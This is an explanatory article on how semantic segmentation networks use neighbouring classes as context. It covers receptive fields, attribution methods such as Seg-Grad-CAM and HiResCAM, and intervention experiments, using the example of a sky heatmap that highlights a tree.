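# Contextual dependence in segmentation models: when a class such as sky is predicted from neighbouring classes such as trees

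## What it means for a label to depend on neighbouring classes

Semantic segmentation is the computer-vision task of assigning a class label, such as sky, road or tree, to every pixel of an image. Neural networks compute each label from a wide stretch of the image rather than a single pixel, so the label in one place can change with what appears elsewhere. Researchers use the term "context" for whatever lies outside the object or area being labelled, such as the car on a road, the monitor behind a keyboard or the tree against the sky. Context often helps a network, but it can also lead to errors when classes that usually appear together do not.

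The best-known example comes from a network trained on street scenes. In *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020) computed a heatmap of the image areas relevant to the class sky, and its brightest part lay on a tree. They suggested that the tree's pixels may be highly informative for predicting sky. This result could be summarised as "the network predicts sky from trees", but that phrase can express at least three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

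### From image to label map

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. The output is a stack of grids, one for each class. Every entry in the stack is a logit, the network's raw score for one class at one pixel, and it has no fixed scale. The softmax function turns the logits at a pixel into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a class = exp(logit of that class) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

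Suppose a network has only three classes, and at some pixel the logits are 4 for sky, 2 for vegetation and 1 for building. The probabilities are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Sky has the highest probability, so the pixel gets the label sky in the label map, the final output with one class per pixel.

Softmax makes each class's probability depend on the logits of all the classes. If an edit elsewhere in the image lowers the vegetation logit from 2 to 0, the probability of sky rises from 0.84 to 0.94, even though the sky logit is unchanged. A method that explains the logit and one that explains the probability can therefore disagree about the same tree without either being wrong.

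The usual measure of accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap of the predicted and true regions of a class divided by the area they cover together. Suppose an image has 100 true sky pixels, and the network labels 110 pixels as sky, 90 of them correctly. The overlap is 90 pixels and the combined area is 120 (90 correct, 20 wrongly labelled as sky and 10 missed), so the IoU is 0.75. The mean IoU, or mIoU, is the average over classes.

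Four datasets supply most of the images in this field. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced street scenes filmed from a car in 50 cities, mainly German ones, with 5,000 finely annotated images and 19 benchmark classes. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes a dataset of about 25,000 images of indoor and outdoor scenes, with a 150-class benchmark. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a retrospective by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, covers Pascal VOC, which combined a public dataset with an annual competition and has a segmentation task with 20 object classes plus "background". *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) introduced a dataset of 328,000 images of everyday scenes with 2.5 million labelled objects.

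The choice of dataset limits which questions can be studied. COCO has no class for sky or grass, as *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (2021) points out, and Pascal VOC labels sky as background. In *COCO-Stuff*, Caesar, Uijlings and Ferrari (2016) added 91 classes of "stuff", meaning amorphous areas such as sky and grass, to COCO's 80 classes of "things", which have a definite shape.

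A label can also depend on neighbouring classes because of how the classes are defined. Cityscapes defines sky as open sky without branches or leaves, and it groups trees with hedges under vegetation. Where a tree's crown meets the sky, the correct label depends partly on whether leaves are present, so some influence of tree pixels on nearby sky labels is part of the task.

### Some effect, more effect, or enough

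Any study of a label has to fix the area that the label covers. Call this the target region, R: for example, the patch of sky above a street. All pixels outside R are context, and a class found there is a context class. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, summarise the network's confidence about the region as the mean probability of the class over its pixels:

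S(c, R) = (sum of the probability of class c over all pixels in R) / (number of pixels in R)

If R has four pixels with sky probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the region score is their mean, 0.8. R has to stay fixed while the image changes, because a region redrawn around the predicted sky after every edit would shrink with it and hide the loss. The label map is also worth checking, since a mean of 0.5 may come from a region where the model is uncertain about every pixel, or from one where it no longer predicts sky in half the pixels and the other half is unchanged.

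Contextual dependence means that the score for a class inside a region R changes when pixels outside R change. Context can raise or lower the score of the correct class. It lowered it in an example from *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, 2019), where a network labelled a cow as a horse but labelled it correctly once the researchers removed its surroundings.

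Two stricter terms concern the label itself. Context is necessary if removing it changes the label in R, and sufficient if it yields the original label even with R's own pixels removed. Both ideas come from work on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) call a set of pixels sufficient if the classifier keeps its answer with every other pixel masked, and necessary if masking that set alone changes the answer. They also require explanations to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set within them would also qualify. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) notes that a cause may be sufficient but unnecessary, necessary but insufficient, or both sufficient and necessary.

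With these terms, we can separate different meanings of "the network predicts sky from trees". It may mean only that the trees have some effect on the sky label, which is plain contextual dependence. This condition is easy to meet, because in a network that mixes information over large areas, many edits to the surroundings will change the score slightly.

Dependence may instead mean that the trees matter more than the sky's own pixels. To test this, one can edit the trees and the sky separately and compare the drops in score, but the difference in their areas complicates the comparison. Sakib and colleagues compute a ratio of this sort using a heatmap that ranks the pixels, blanking the top fifth outside the target and the top fifth inside it, so a small object in a large scene loses far fewer pixels than its surroundings do.

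Or it may mean that the trees are enough, so the network would still label the gap as sky if the sky were blanked out. In its strong sense, the claim that sky is predicted from trees is true only if the trees outweigh the sky or suffice without it. A nonzero effect of the trees does not establish either. The following example uses invented numbers to show the difference.

| Image given to the network | Mean sky probability over R |
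|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 |
| Trees replaced by grey, sky intact | 0.88 |
| Sky replaced by grey, trees intact | 0.30 |
| Everything replaced by grey | 0.28 |

Removing the trees lowers the score by 0.07, so they have some effect, but less than the sky, whose removal lowers it by 0.65. If another class has the highest probability in R once the sky is removed, the trees are not enough to produce the label. In the bottom row, which is a control, an entirely grey image scores 0.28, so the trees account for only 0.02 of the 0.30 scored without the sky. Kelly and Chockler allow for the extreme case in which a fully masked image already receives the class, which makes the explanation the empty set.

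The three claims cannot be ranked so that each implies the weaker ones. Suppose that the sky's own pixels and the trees would each be enough to produce the label alone. Greying out the trees then changes nothing, because the sky is still there, even though the trees are sufficient. A removal test that finds no effect therefore leaves open whether the context is sufficient. The reverse happens with a flat grey patch that could be sky, wall or road. The surroundings determine which label it gets, but they might not determine a label if the patch were removed. In that case, both the patch and its context are necessary and neither is sufficient, so there is no good answer to which matters more.

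It is hard to test directly whether context is enough to produce a label. In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) trained networks on composite pictures of birds, in which 95% of landbirds stood on land backgrounds and 95% of waterbirds on water. They then filled the bird's pixels with a neutral average colour and left the background unchanged. The networks still marked out the bird's area with an IoU of roughly 0.80 or more, which Achara and colleagues read as evidence that background alone can locate the bird. But the fill left a flat, bird-shaped patch, whose edges may have revealed the bird's location. In their other dataset, of real photographs of cats and dogs, the same edit could make the network label the whole region as background.

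Sufficient context is also weaker evidence of dependence than the word "sufficient" suggests. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that was enough for a classifier to predict "ladybug". Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the prediction to a young newt, while the complete photograph gave "ladybug" again. In another example, the sufficient pixels for "washbasin" produced that label with a confidence of 0.04, against 0.6 for the full image. Context that is sufficient on its own may therefore have little effect in the full scene, so a report of sufficient context should give the confidence score along with the label.

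### Cues that are not context classes

When a network uses trees to predict sky, trees are a context class. A network can also use information that doesn't come from any neighbouring class, and a careless test will attribute the effect of that information to the neighbouring classes.

Position in the image is an obvious cue for sky other than neighbouring trees. Choi, Kim and Choo (2020), in *Cars Can't Fly up in the Sky*, divided the Cityscapes images into three horizontal bands. Road makes up 36.9% of pixels overall, but 0.006% of the upper band and 87.9% of the lower one. Vegetation makes up 35.4% of the upper band and 0.3% of the lower one. Trees and sky both appear near the top of the image, so a network that had learned to use height in the image as a cue for sky would show a statistical link between sky and trees without using the trees.

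Cordts and colleagues measured how well position alone predicts labels. For each pixel location, they predicted the most frequent training label at that location in every test image, regardless of what the image contained. This scored an IoU of 80.0% for road and 22.1% for sky. The best fully convolutional network in the same paper, a standard design of the time, reached 93.9% for sky. Position is therefore a real cue, but a weak one for outlining the sky. Removing the trees does not change this cue, because R stays at the top of the image.

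Image borders can be a cue too. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) examines photographs of skin lesions, most of which sit near the centre of the frame. Many networks pad the edges of an image with zeros, which gives them information about which pixels are near the border. Because edge pixels in the training set were nearly always healthy skin, the network learned to treat them as background and then missed lesions near the border. Cropping the training images at random places fixed the problem.

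In the same paper, a network trained on fetal ultrasound images with text and measuring marks added by clinicians did worse once the researchers erased the marks. For views of the fetal head, the Dice score (an overlap measure closely related to IoU) fell from 77.0% to 70.9%. The predictions also shifted in recordings where a sonographer added marks to a frozen frame, even though the anatomy underneath was unchanged.

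Context also includes scene type and lighting. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) count both as context but limit their measurements to objects that occur together, which can be removed one at a time.

### Attribution and intervention

Attribution is one of two ways to look for dependence. It uses the network's internal activations or its gradients, which measure how much a score would change if a pixel or an internal feature changed very slightly. The result is an attribution map, a heatmap that assigns each part of the image a share of responsibility for the prediction. The sky heatmap is an example. Gradient methods are fast, since they need little more than one backward pass through the network, and they require no edited images. However, a gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change, so the gradient at a tree pixel does not show what would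 happen to the sky label if the tree were absent. Sakib and colleagues add that gradient maps can reflect features that merely occur together, and that a convincing map may still lack faithfulness, meaning agreement with what actually changes the output.

Intervention means altering the image, running the network again and comparing the outputs. Shetty and colleagues erased single objects and checked whether the segmentation of the remaining classes changed. Hoyer and colleagues searched for the smallest piece of context that restores the label of region R after everything outside R is removed. Their search can return an empty map if the region needs no context. Repeated interventions can also produce a heatmap, so the form of the output does not distinguish the two approaches. Sakib and colleagues compared both kinds of heatmap and found that those built from interventions better identified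 pixels whose removal lowers the region score, while one of the gradient methods was the fastest and most stable.

Contextual dependence is defined by what happens when the context changes, so intervention tests it more directly. However, each intervention tests only the specific change made. Covering a tree with a grey rectangle introduces an object that may never have appeared in the network's training data, and a realistic fill replaces the tree with something else, perhaps a building or more sky. The result also applies only to the network tested, not to the pair of classes in general. *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models* (2026) reports that convolutional networks relied mostly on nearby pixels, while architectures with global operations used a wider area, so the same tree could affect one model's prediction and have little effect on another's.

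## How pixels of other classes come to influence a label

A tree can affect the label of a patch of sky only if the network uses the tree's pixels to compute that label. In most segmentation networks, this computation starts with convolution. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over the image and computes each output value from the pixels under it, often a 3×3 square. A second such layer works on the first layer's output, so its values depend on 5×5 pixels of the image. With a third layer, the square grows to 7×7, as in the example in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021). This square is the receptive field, the part of the input image that can affect a given unit or output pixel.

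Each extra 3×3 convolutional layer extends the reach by only one pixel in every direction, so it would take 100 layers for the nearest treetop to influence the label of a sky pixel 100 pixels above it. Practical networks use methods that extend the reach with fewer layers.

One shortcut for letting a wider area influence each label is to shrink the image inside the network. The U-Net, a common design for medical images that Loos, Pardasani and Awasthi (2024) describe in *Demystifying the Effect of Receptive Field Size in U-Net Models*, has an encoder that repeatedly reduces its feature maps (the grids of activations that each layer passes on). After four halvings, the maps have one position for every 16 image pixels along each side. A 3×3 kernel at the bottleneck, the coarsest level, then spans at least 48 image pixels along each side and may cover both tree and sky. A decoder enlarges the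 maps again and skip connections bring in fine detail from the encoder, so each final label combines this detail with coarse information about the surroundings.

Dilated convolution widens the receptive field without shrinking the feature maps. It spreads the kernel's nine weights apart, skipping the pixels between them. *Multi-Scale Context Aggregation by Dilated Convolutions* (Yu and Koltun, 2015) stacks layers with spacings of 1, 2 and 4, which give receptive fields of 3×3, 7×7 and 15×15. The width roughly doubles with each layer, while each layer adds the same number of weights.

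Pooling can give each pixel information from the whole image. *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2016) starts from errors such as a fully convolutional network (FCN) labelling a boat on a river "car" because of its shape. The proposed network, PSPNet, averages the last feature map over the entire image and over the cells of 2×2, 3×3 and 6×6 grids. It then attaches these averages to the features at every position, so a sky pixel receives a summary that includes every tree in the picture. On ADE20K, this raised the mIoU from 37.23% to 41.68%. The whole-image average alone reached 40.07%, so much of the gain came from a summary without location information.

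A pooled average gives every position in a cell the same summary, whatever that position needs. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Neuron-level Selective Context Aggregation for Scene Segmentation*, point out that sea is stronger evidence than mountain that a nearby sand-coloured area is beach. Their network computes a separate weight for each pair of positions in each image:

new features at i = W₁xᵢ + (sum over other positions j of aᵢⱼW₂xⱼ) / (sum over other positions j of aᵢⱼ)

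Here xᵢ is the list of features at position i, W₁ and W₂ are matrices fixed after training, and aᵢⱼ is the weight that position j receives for this image. A sky position could thus give much more weight to a treetop than to a parked car. Attention works similarly. Two later networks, PSANet and DANet, also link each position to all the others. *Image Segmentation with transformers* (2025) explains that the self-attention layers in transformers let every patch of the image relate to every other.

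### Theoretical and effective receptive fields

The square that grows from 3×3 to 7×7 is the theoretical receptive field. Only pixels inside it can affect the output, and some of them may have almost no effect. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) calls the area whose pixels have a non-negligible influence the "effective receptive field", and measures that influence by the gradient of one output value with respect to each input pixel.

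The two fields differ because central pixels have more paths to the output. Take a single row of pixels and three layers with kernels three pixels wide. The numbers of paths from the seven pixels in the field to the output are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one. With more layers, the pattern approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve. For n layers with kernels of width k and equal weights, the theoretical width and the spread of the bell curve are:

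theoretical width = n(k − 1) + 1

standard deviation = √(n(k² − 1) / 12)

With 3×3 kernels, going from 25 layers to 100 widens the theoretical receptive field from 51 pixels to 201, but the standard deviation of the bell-shaped curve of pixel influence only doubles, from about 4 pixels to 8. Luo and colleagues derived the same shape for the typical size of the influence when the weights are random.

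They also measured a network for street scenes with a theoretical field of 505×505 pixels. Training widened the diameter of its effective field from about 100 pixels to about 150, which still covered only about 7% of the theoretical area. In their analysis, subsampling and dilation widened the effective field, and skip connections narrowed it. These measurements are averages over many inputs and do not distinguish between classes, so they indicate how far away a tree could typically affect a label, but not whether trees affect it more than walls do.

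Enlarging a network's theoretical receptive field does not necessarily make it use more context. In *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation*, Dos Santos Silva and Comin (2026) trained 160 versions of a U-Net to outline blood vessels. The effective receptive field levelled off near 20 pixels, even when larger kernels extended the theoretical one. They then trained a network on separate patches of the images, which removed all context from outside each patch. For microscope images, accuracy stopped improving once the patches reached 32×32 pixels. For photographs of the retina, it kept improving modestly with larger patches, perhaps because the retina has a fixed layout, unlike the small pieces of brain tissue in the microscope images.

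### Why training rewards the use of context

The effective field of the street-scene network grew during training, which suggests that distant pixels helped to reduce its errors. A calculation with invented numbers shows how they can. Suppose that a patch must be either sky or a white wall. Its surroundings supply a prior, p, the probability of sky before anyone looks at the patch. The patch supplies two likelihoods, which express how well its appearance fits each class. Bayes' rule combines them:

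probability of sky = (sky likelihood × p) / (sky likelihood × p + wall likelihood × (1 − p))

A pale, flat patch fits sky (0.6) and wall (0.5) almost equally well. A blue patch with clouds also fits sky (0.6) but hardly ever occurs on a white wall (0.01). Treetops below a patch make sky likely before the patch's own appearance is considered, and furniture below it makes sky unlikely.

| Patch | Treetops below (p = 0.9) | Furniture below (p = 0.05) |
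|---|---|---|
| Pale and flat | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Blue with clouds | 0.998 | 0.76 |

Context affects a label most where local evidence is weak. The surroundings determine the label of the pale patch. They also change the probability for the blue patch, but its label remains sky in both rooms and landscapes.

A segmentation network does not apply this formula explicitly, but the usual training objective pushes it towards similar answers. The cross-entropy loss at a pixel is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Suppose that sky and wall are equally common and the network uses only the patch. A pale patch of real sky then gets a probability of 0.55 and a loss of 0.61. Taking the treetops into account cuts the loss to 0.09. For the blue patch, the loss falls only from 0.017 to 0.002. Using the treetops therefore reduces the loss about 35 times as much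 for the pale patch as for the blue one, so training encourages the network to use them much more for the pale patch. The loss does not distinguish a reliable association from one that holds only in the training images.

Loos and colleagues tested the role of local evidence with ten U-Nets that had about 31 million weights each but different theoretical receptive fields, from 54 to 570 pixels. In X-ray images, where lungs stand out by contrast, the Dice score was 0.960 with the smallest field and 0.967 with the largest. In ultrasound images, where contrast is poor, the score rose from 0.775 to 0.967 for fetal heads and from 0.469 to 0.795 for nerves. The pattern was the same in artificial images, where the smallest field was enough to segment filled shapes perfectly, but a larger one was needed to fill in shapes shown only as outlines.

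This supports the general lesson better than it supports any claim about neighbouring classes, because a wider field also takes in more of the object. The box around a typical fetal head had about 67 times the area of the smallest field. For nerves, most of the improvement came before the field was much larger than the nerve, and the score was already 0.753 with a field of 146 pixels. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the target's own pixels rather than from context.

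*Adaptive Context Network for Scene Parsing* (2019) is based on the observation that some pixels need more global context than others. Its network adjusts how much whole-image information it adds at each position.

### From explicit rules to learned context

Before deep learning, researchers often wrote the influence of neighbours into the model by hand. Csurka, Volpi and Chidlovskii (2023), in *Semantic Image Segmentation*, describe how many systems did this with random fields. Such a model gives every possible label map a cost and looks for the cheapest one. In its simplest form, the cost is:

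cost = sum over pixels of U(label) + sum over neighbouring pairs of V(label, neighbour's label)

U is high when a label fits the local appearance badly, and V is high when two labels fit together badly. In the common Potts version, V penalises any two neighbours with different labels, which smooths the map but treats sky beside tree the same as sky beside sofa. Other models, including one by Ladický and colleagues in 2010, added statistics about which classes occur together.

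By 2014 it was still unclear how much such models gained from context. Mottaghi, Chen and colleagues, in *The Role of Context for Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation*, labelled all the pixels of 10,103 Pascal VOC images with 540 categories, including sky, grass and water. The 20 original object classes had covered only 29.3% of the pixels. They then gave an existing segmentation method an extra input recording which context classes appeared in a box around each candidate object. The average score rose only from 38.29 to 38.83, but aeroplanes gained 4.2 points and boats 3.5, while motorbikes lost 1.5.

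In object detection, where the task is to draw a box around each object, Mottaghi and colleagues found that accuracy depended heavily on how a model used context. An earlier model, which arranged classes in a tree and learned which ones occur together and where, raised average precision only from 26.6 to 28.2, even when given the true labels of 33 context classes. Their own detector, which scored the areas above, below and beside each object as part of the search, reached 30.8 with predicted, and thus imperfect, labels. For very small objects, precision rose from 2.1 to 7.6. When a distant boat covers only a few pixels, the water around it is a better clue than its shape.

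Deep networks learn local appearance and context together from the labelled images, so nobody has to specify that sky often appears with trees. Researchers have to infer the strength of that association from the network's behaviour, because it is spread over millions of weights, whereas in a random field it may be an entry in V.

### How far a change can travel

Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, measured how far a pixel's influence extends by changing one part of an image and checking the labels in another. They used five networks and 150 Cityscapes images in which vehicles covered at least 8% of the area. For each image, they searched for small changes to the pixels of static classes, such as road and building, that would make the network label vehicles and other moving objects as the nearest background class. They left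 the moving objects' own pixels unchanged. They then repeated the search with a minimum distance between the changed pixels and any moving object.

The table gives the share of target pixels to which the model assigned the chosen wrong label. The search stopped at 90%, so no share in the table can be higher.

| Network | Main source of context | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
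|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | Ordinary convolution | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | Dilated convolution | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | Attention | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | Pyramid pooling | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | Learned links between all positions | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

At 100 pixels, the plain FCN no longer responded, while the three networks with pooling or links across the whole image still mislabelled 43% to 65% of the target pixels. These three share the FCN's backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, so the added context modules are the likely cause. The exact ranking is less certain. When Nakka and Salzmann capped the combined size of the changes instead of the change to any one pixel, PSPNet's figure at 100 pixels fell to 23%, while PSANet's stayed high, at 66%.

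Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to distant changes, but their figures fit better with context modules being the cause. On unaltered images, DANet had an mIoU of 0.67 and the FCN 0.66, a trivial difference compared with the gap in sensitivity, 43% against 0%. DRN was slightly less accurate than the FCN but more sensitive.

In another test, they used 100 images to compute a single pattern meant to disrupt many images when placed at the centre, then tried it on 400 others. A pattern covering 2.3% of the image changed PSANet's labels for 60% of all pixels, PSPNet's for 11% and the FCN's for 4%.

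These experiments measure worst-case sensitivity, which can be large even if a network relies little on distant pixels in everyday scenes. Suppose each of 10,000 distant pixels can shift the logit for car by at most 0.001. If a search changes every pixel in the direction that lowers the logit, the total shift can reach 10, enough to overturn almost any label. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel out and the total is typically about 0.1. Ordinary variation in a road surface is much closer to the random case.

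The altered pixels also kept their own labels, such as road, more than 98% of the time, so the disappearance of a context class does not explain why the cars' labels changed. Nakka and Salzmann showed that distant pixels can strongly influence a label. This does not establish whether the network normally treats road as evidence for cars, or trees as evidence for sky. The FCN's 0% also does not prove that distant objects never affect it, since the search allowed only small changes and removing a whole building is a large one.

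### Measurements on recent networks

Few studies have measured the reach of transformers in segmentation, and distant pixels may have little effect even when attention covers the whole image. *Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization* (Buglakova, Archit and colleagues, 2025) compared a U-Net with UNETR, which has a transformer encoder, on three-dimensional microscope images. These images are too large to process whole, so the networks label them in blocks, or tiles. UNETR's theoretical field covered the entire tile, but its effective field was the same as the U-Net's. Only the three central patches, each 16 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) wide, had a large effect on the central prediction.

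The same experiments showed that context can also influence a label through normalisation. Many networks rescale their feature maps between layers, and one method, instance normalisation, does this using the mean and variance of the whole tile, so a change anywhere in the tile affects every prediction. Buglakova and colleagues had the U-Net label the same area twice, as part of two overlapping tiles, and excluded the tile borders, where local context is incomplete. With instance normalisation, the two predictions of object boundaries differed by between 0.05 and 0.16, measured as 1 minus the Dice score. With fixed values for the mean and variance, they matched exactly. The effective field looked the same under both methods, so a gradient map can miss distant influence that is tiny for each pixel but large enough in total to change labels.

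Studies test accuracy more often than they measure how far a pixel's influence extends. *FoR-Net* (2026) reports that wider dilation consistently improved its results on Cityscapes. This suggests that the extra context was useful, but doesn't show which pixels supplied it. A comparison of twelve medical architectures, covered below, tests influence more directly by replacing image patches.

Buglakova and colleagues, like dos Santos Silva and Comin, trained their networks for fixed sets of classes, so their results may not carry over to promptable segmenters, which outline whatever a user points at, or to open-vocabulary segmenters, which accept class names as free text. In both, the label also depends on the user's input, so measuring the effect of context would require keeping the prompt or the list of class names fixed while changing the surroundings.

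## Seg-Grad-CAM and the sky heatmap that highlighted a tree

A heatmap for a single class marks particular places in a particular image, unlike a measurement of receptive fields. Vinogradova and colleagues made the sky heatmap with Seg-Grad-CAM, their adaptation of a popular method for image classifiers. The heatmap has a bright patch on a tree. Whether this means the network used the tree to label the sky depends on what Seg-Grad-CAM computes.

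### Grad-CAM for image classifiers

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced gradient-weighted class activation mapping to mark the parts of a picture that support a classifier's answer, such as "tiger cat". The method works on the feature maps of one convolutional layer, usually the last, where the maps respond to parts of objects but still have a rough spatial layout. It has four steps:

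1. Compute the gradient of the class's logit, y, with respect to every activation in every feature map.
2. Average the gradients over each feature map Aₖ to get one weight, wₖ, for the whole map.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results.
4. Set negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU, and enlarge the grid to the size of the picture.

In symbols:

wₖ = (sum of ∂y/∂Aₖ over all positions) / (number of positions)

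heatmap = ReLU(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + …)

The result is coarse: in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had only 14×14 cells before enlargement.

Seg-Grad-CAM clips negative values to keep only the features that raise the chosen class's logit, since negative areas probably belong to other classes. Without clipping, the maps sometimes spread beyond the chosen class. Clipping also means that a tree whose features lower the sky logit gets no heat, so the map cannot show context that lowers a class's logit.

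The averaging in step 2 loses no information in some classifiers. An older method, CAM, applied only to networks that average each final feature map over the whole image and compute the logit as a weighted sum of those averages. Every position in such a map affects the logit equally, so the gradients within a map are all the same. A segmentation network has a separate logit for every pixel, and a given position in a feature map usually affects some of those logits more than others.

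### The sky map

Vinogradova and colleagues kept this procedure and changed the score. They replaced the classifier's single logit with a sum:

y = sum of the class's logits over all pixels in M

Here M is a set of output pixels chosen by the user. It can be a single pixel, the pixels of one object or the entire image.

They trained a U-Net on Cityscapes and computed heatmaps from a convolutional layer at the bottleneck. In one example, M was a single pixel and the class was Flat, which covers roads and pavements. The heatmap mostly highlighted similar pixels of the same class. In the other example, M contained every pixel of the image and the class was Sky. The strongest response was on a tree, which belongs to the class Nature. They wrote that the tree's pixels "may be highly informative to predict Sky pixels".

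The evidence is one heatmap of one image. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers did not alter the tree to see whether the sky labels changed, and they left quantitative tests on a synthetic dataset for future work. They released their code, with notebooks for two kinds of U-Net on Cityscapes and for an artificial dataset from Hoyer and colleagues, so others can repeat this kind of analysis.

Later descriptions can lose the caution of the original. Li and Chan (2023), in *Gastro-Intestinal Tract Segmentation Using an Explainable 3D Unet*, describe the tree's pixels as highlighted, "indicating these are informative" for predicting sky. They omit the original's "may", which signalled that nobody had tested the idea.

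### Heat on a tree that has no effect

A small example with invented numbers shows how Seg-Grad-CAM can highlight a tree that doesn't contribute to the score. The image is a strip of four pixels, two of sky followed by two of tree. The layer has two feature maps, A₁, which is active on the sky, and A₂, which is active on the tree. The score is the sum of the sky logits at the two sky pixels.

| | Pixel 1 (sky) | Pixel 2 (sky) | Pixel 3 (tree) | Pixel 4 (tree) |
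|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations A₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Activations A₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradients for A₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradients for A₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seg-Grad-CAM | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gradient × activation at each pixel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 2/4 = 0.5 for A₁ and 1/4 = 0.25 for A₂. Seg-Grad-CAM therefore gives each sky pixel 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and each tree pixel 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so the tree is the brightest part of the map.

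The simplest network with these gradients adds A₁ at pixels 1 and 2 to A₂ at pixel 1, for a score of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The activations on the tree are not part of this sum, so if they rose from 3 to 100, the score would still be 2, but the heat on the tree would rise from 0.75 to 25. A₂ gets a positive weight because activating it at pixel 1 would raise the score. It is inactive there, but Seg-Grad-CAM applies the weight to the whole map, including the tree, where A₂ is strongly active.

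Vinogradova and colleagues note that the pixels in M affect the heatmap only by setting the weights, so the heat can extend beyond those pixels' receptive field, to places that cannot influence them. They suggest limiting the heatmap to the areas directly relevant to M.

The same fault occurs in trained networks. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a classifier that could not use the bottom 24% of its input. They took a standard design and permanently zeroed the weights connecting the lower 9 of the 14 rows in its last feature maps to the rest of the network. The classifier still chose the right class out of 1,000 for 66.5% of images, compared with 71.5% for the same design without this change.

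They then tested it on two sets of 100 pictures, each showing one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blocked part. They scored each map from 0, for no heat in the blocked part, to 100, for all of its heat there. Grad-CAM scored 22.7 on one set and 21.6 on the other. An evenly lit map would score about 49, so Grad-CAM did much better than a map that ignores location, but the correct score for this network is zero. Six other methods that use one weight per feature map also put heat in the blocked part.

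### Multiplying at each position

The last row of the four-pixel table avoids the error by multiplying each activation by the gradient at the same position before adding up the feature maps:

heatmap = ReLU(sum over k of ∂y/∂Aₖ × Aₖ, position by position)

A₂ then contributes nothing, because it has a gradient only at pixel 1 and activations only at pixels 3 and 4. Draelos and Carin proposed this formula for classifiers in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020). In chest scans, they found that Grad-CAM could make it look as if a network had based a lung finding on the heart or the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

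HiResCAM's map provably shows exactly which positions raised the logit if the network's last convolutional layer feeds directly into a single fully connected layer. In such a network, the products at all positions add up to the logit, apart from a constant. Draelos and Carin state that this guarantee does not extend to other networks. It does not cover a U-Net's bottleneck, because the whole decoder lies between that layer and the logits.

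Even where the proof holds, it concerns positions in the feature map, and each position draws on a wider area of the image. In the test by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, HiResCAM put no heat in the blocked part, but it left 61% of the image blank when only 24% was out of the network's reach. The other 37% was blank but could still affect the answer through the receptive fields of positions higher up. Similarly, a tree could affect the sky label through the activations at a sky position, even if the HiResCAM map showed heat only on the sky.

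Two groups applied HiResCAM's formula to segmentation. In 2023, Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau argued in *Seg-XRes-CAM* that Seg-Grad-CAM cannot properly explain one region of a label map, because it weights every part of a feature map equally, wherever the region lies. Their method takes the average or maximum of the gradients in each small window, then multiplies the result by the activations. The window size sets how much location information the heatmap keeps. A one-cell window gives HiResCAM's formula, while averaging over a window as large as the feature map gives Grad-CAM's.

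Hasany and colleagues compared the methods on sample photographs from COCO and on abdominal scans, using two convolutional networks and one with a transformer encoder. They used RISE as a reference. It covers an image with random masks, runs the network on each masked version and gives more weight to the masks that preserve the region's label. With 2,000 masks per explanation, the RISE maps looked more like those of Seg-XRes-CAM than those of Seg-Grad-CAM. RISE is a useful reference because it uses no gradients, but they judged the agreement by eye.

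Sakib and colleagues object that neither the Seg-Grad-CAM paper nor the Seg-XRes-CAM paper tested faithfulness by direct intervention. This is slightly too strong for the Seg-XRes-CAM paper, in which Hasany and colleagues took two sample images, masked everything except the pixels with heat above 0.2, and checked whether the chosen region kept its label. Taking the maximum in each window preserved more of the image and more of the label than averaging did, and averaging could fail completely on a picture of a bird. They concluded that their maps are often too fine to contain enough of the image for the prediction. The check measures whether the highlighted area is sufficient, but not what happens when a particular context class disappears.

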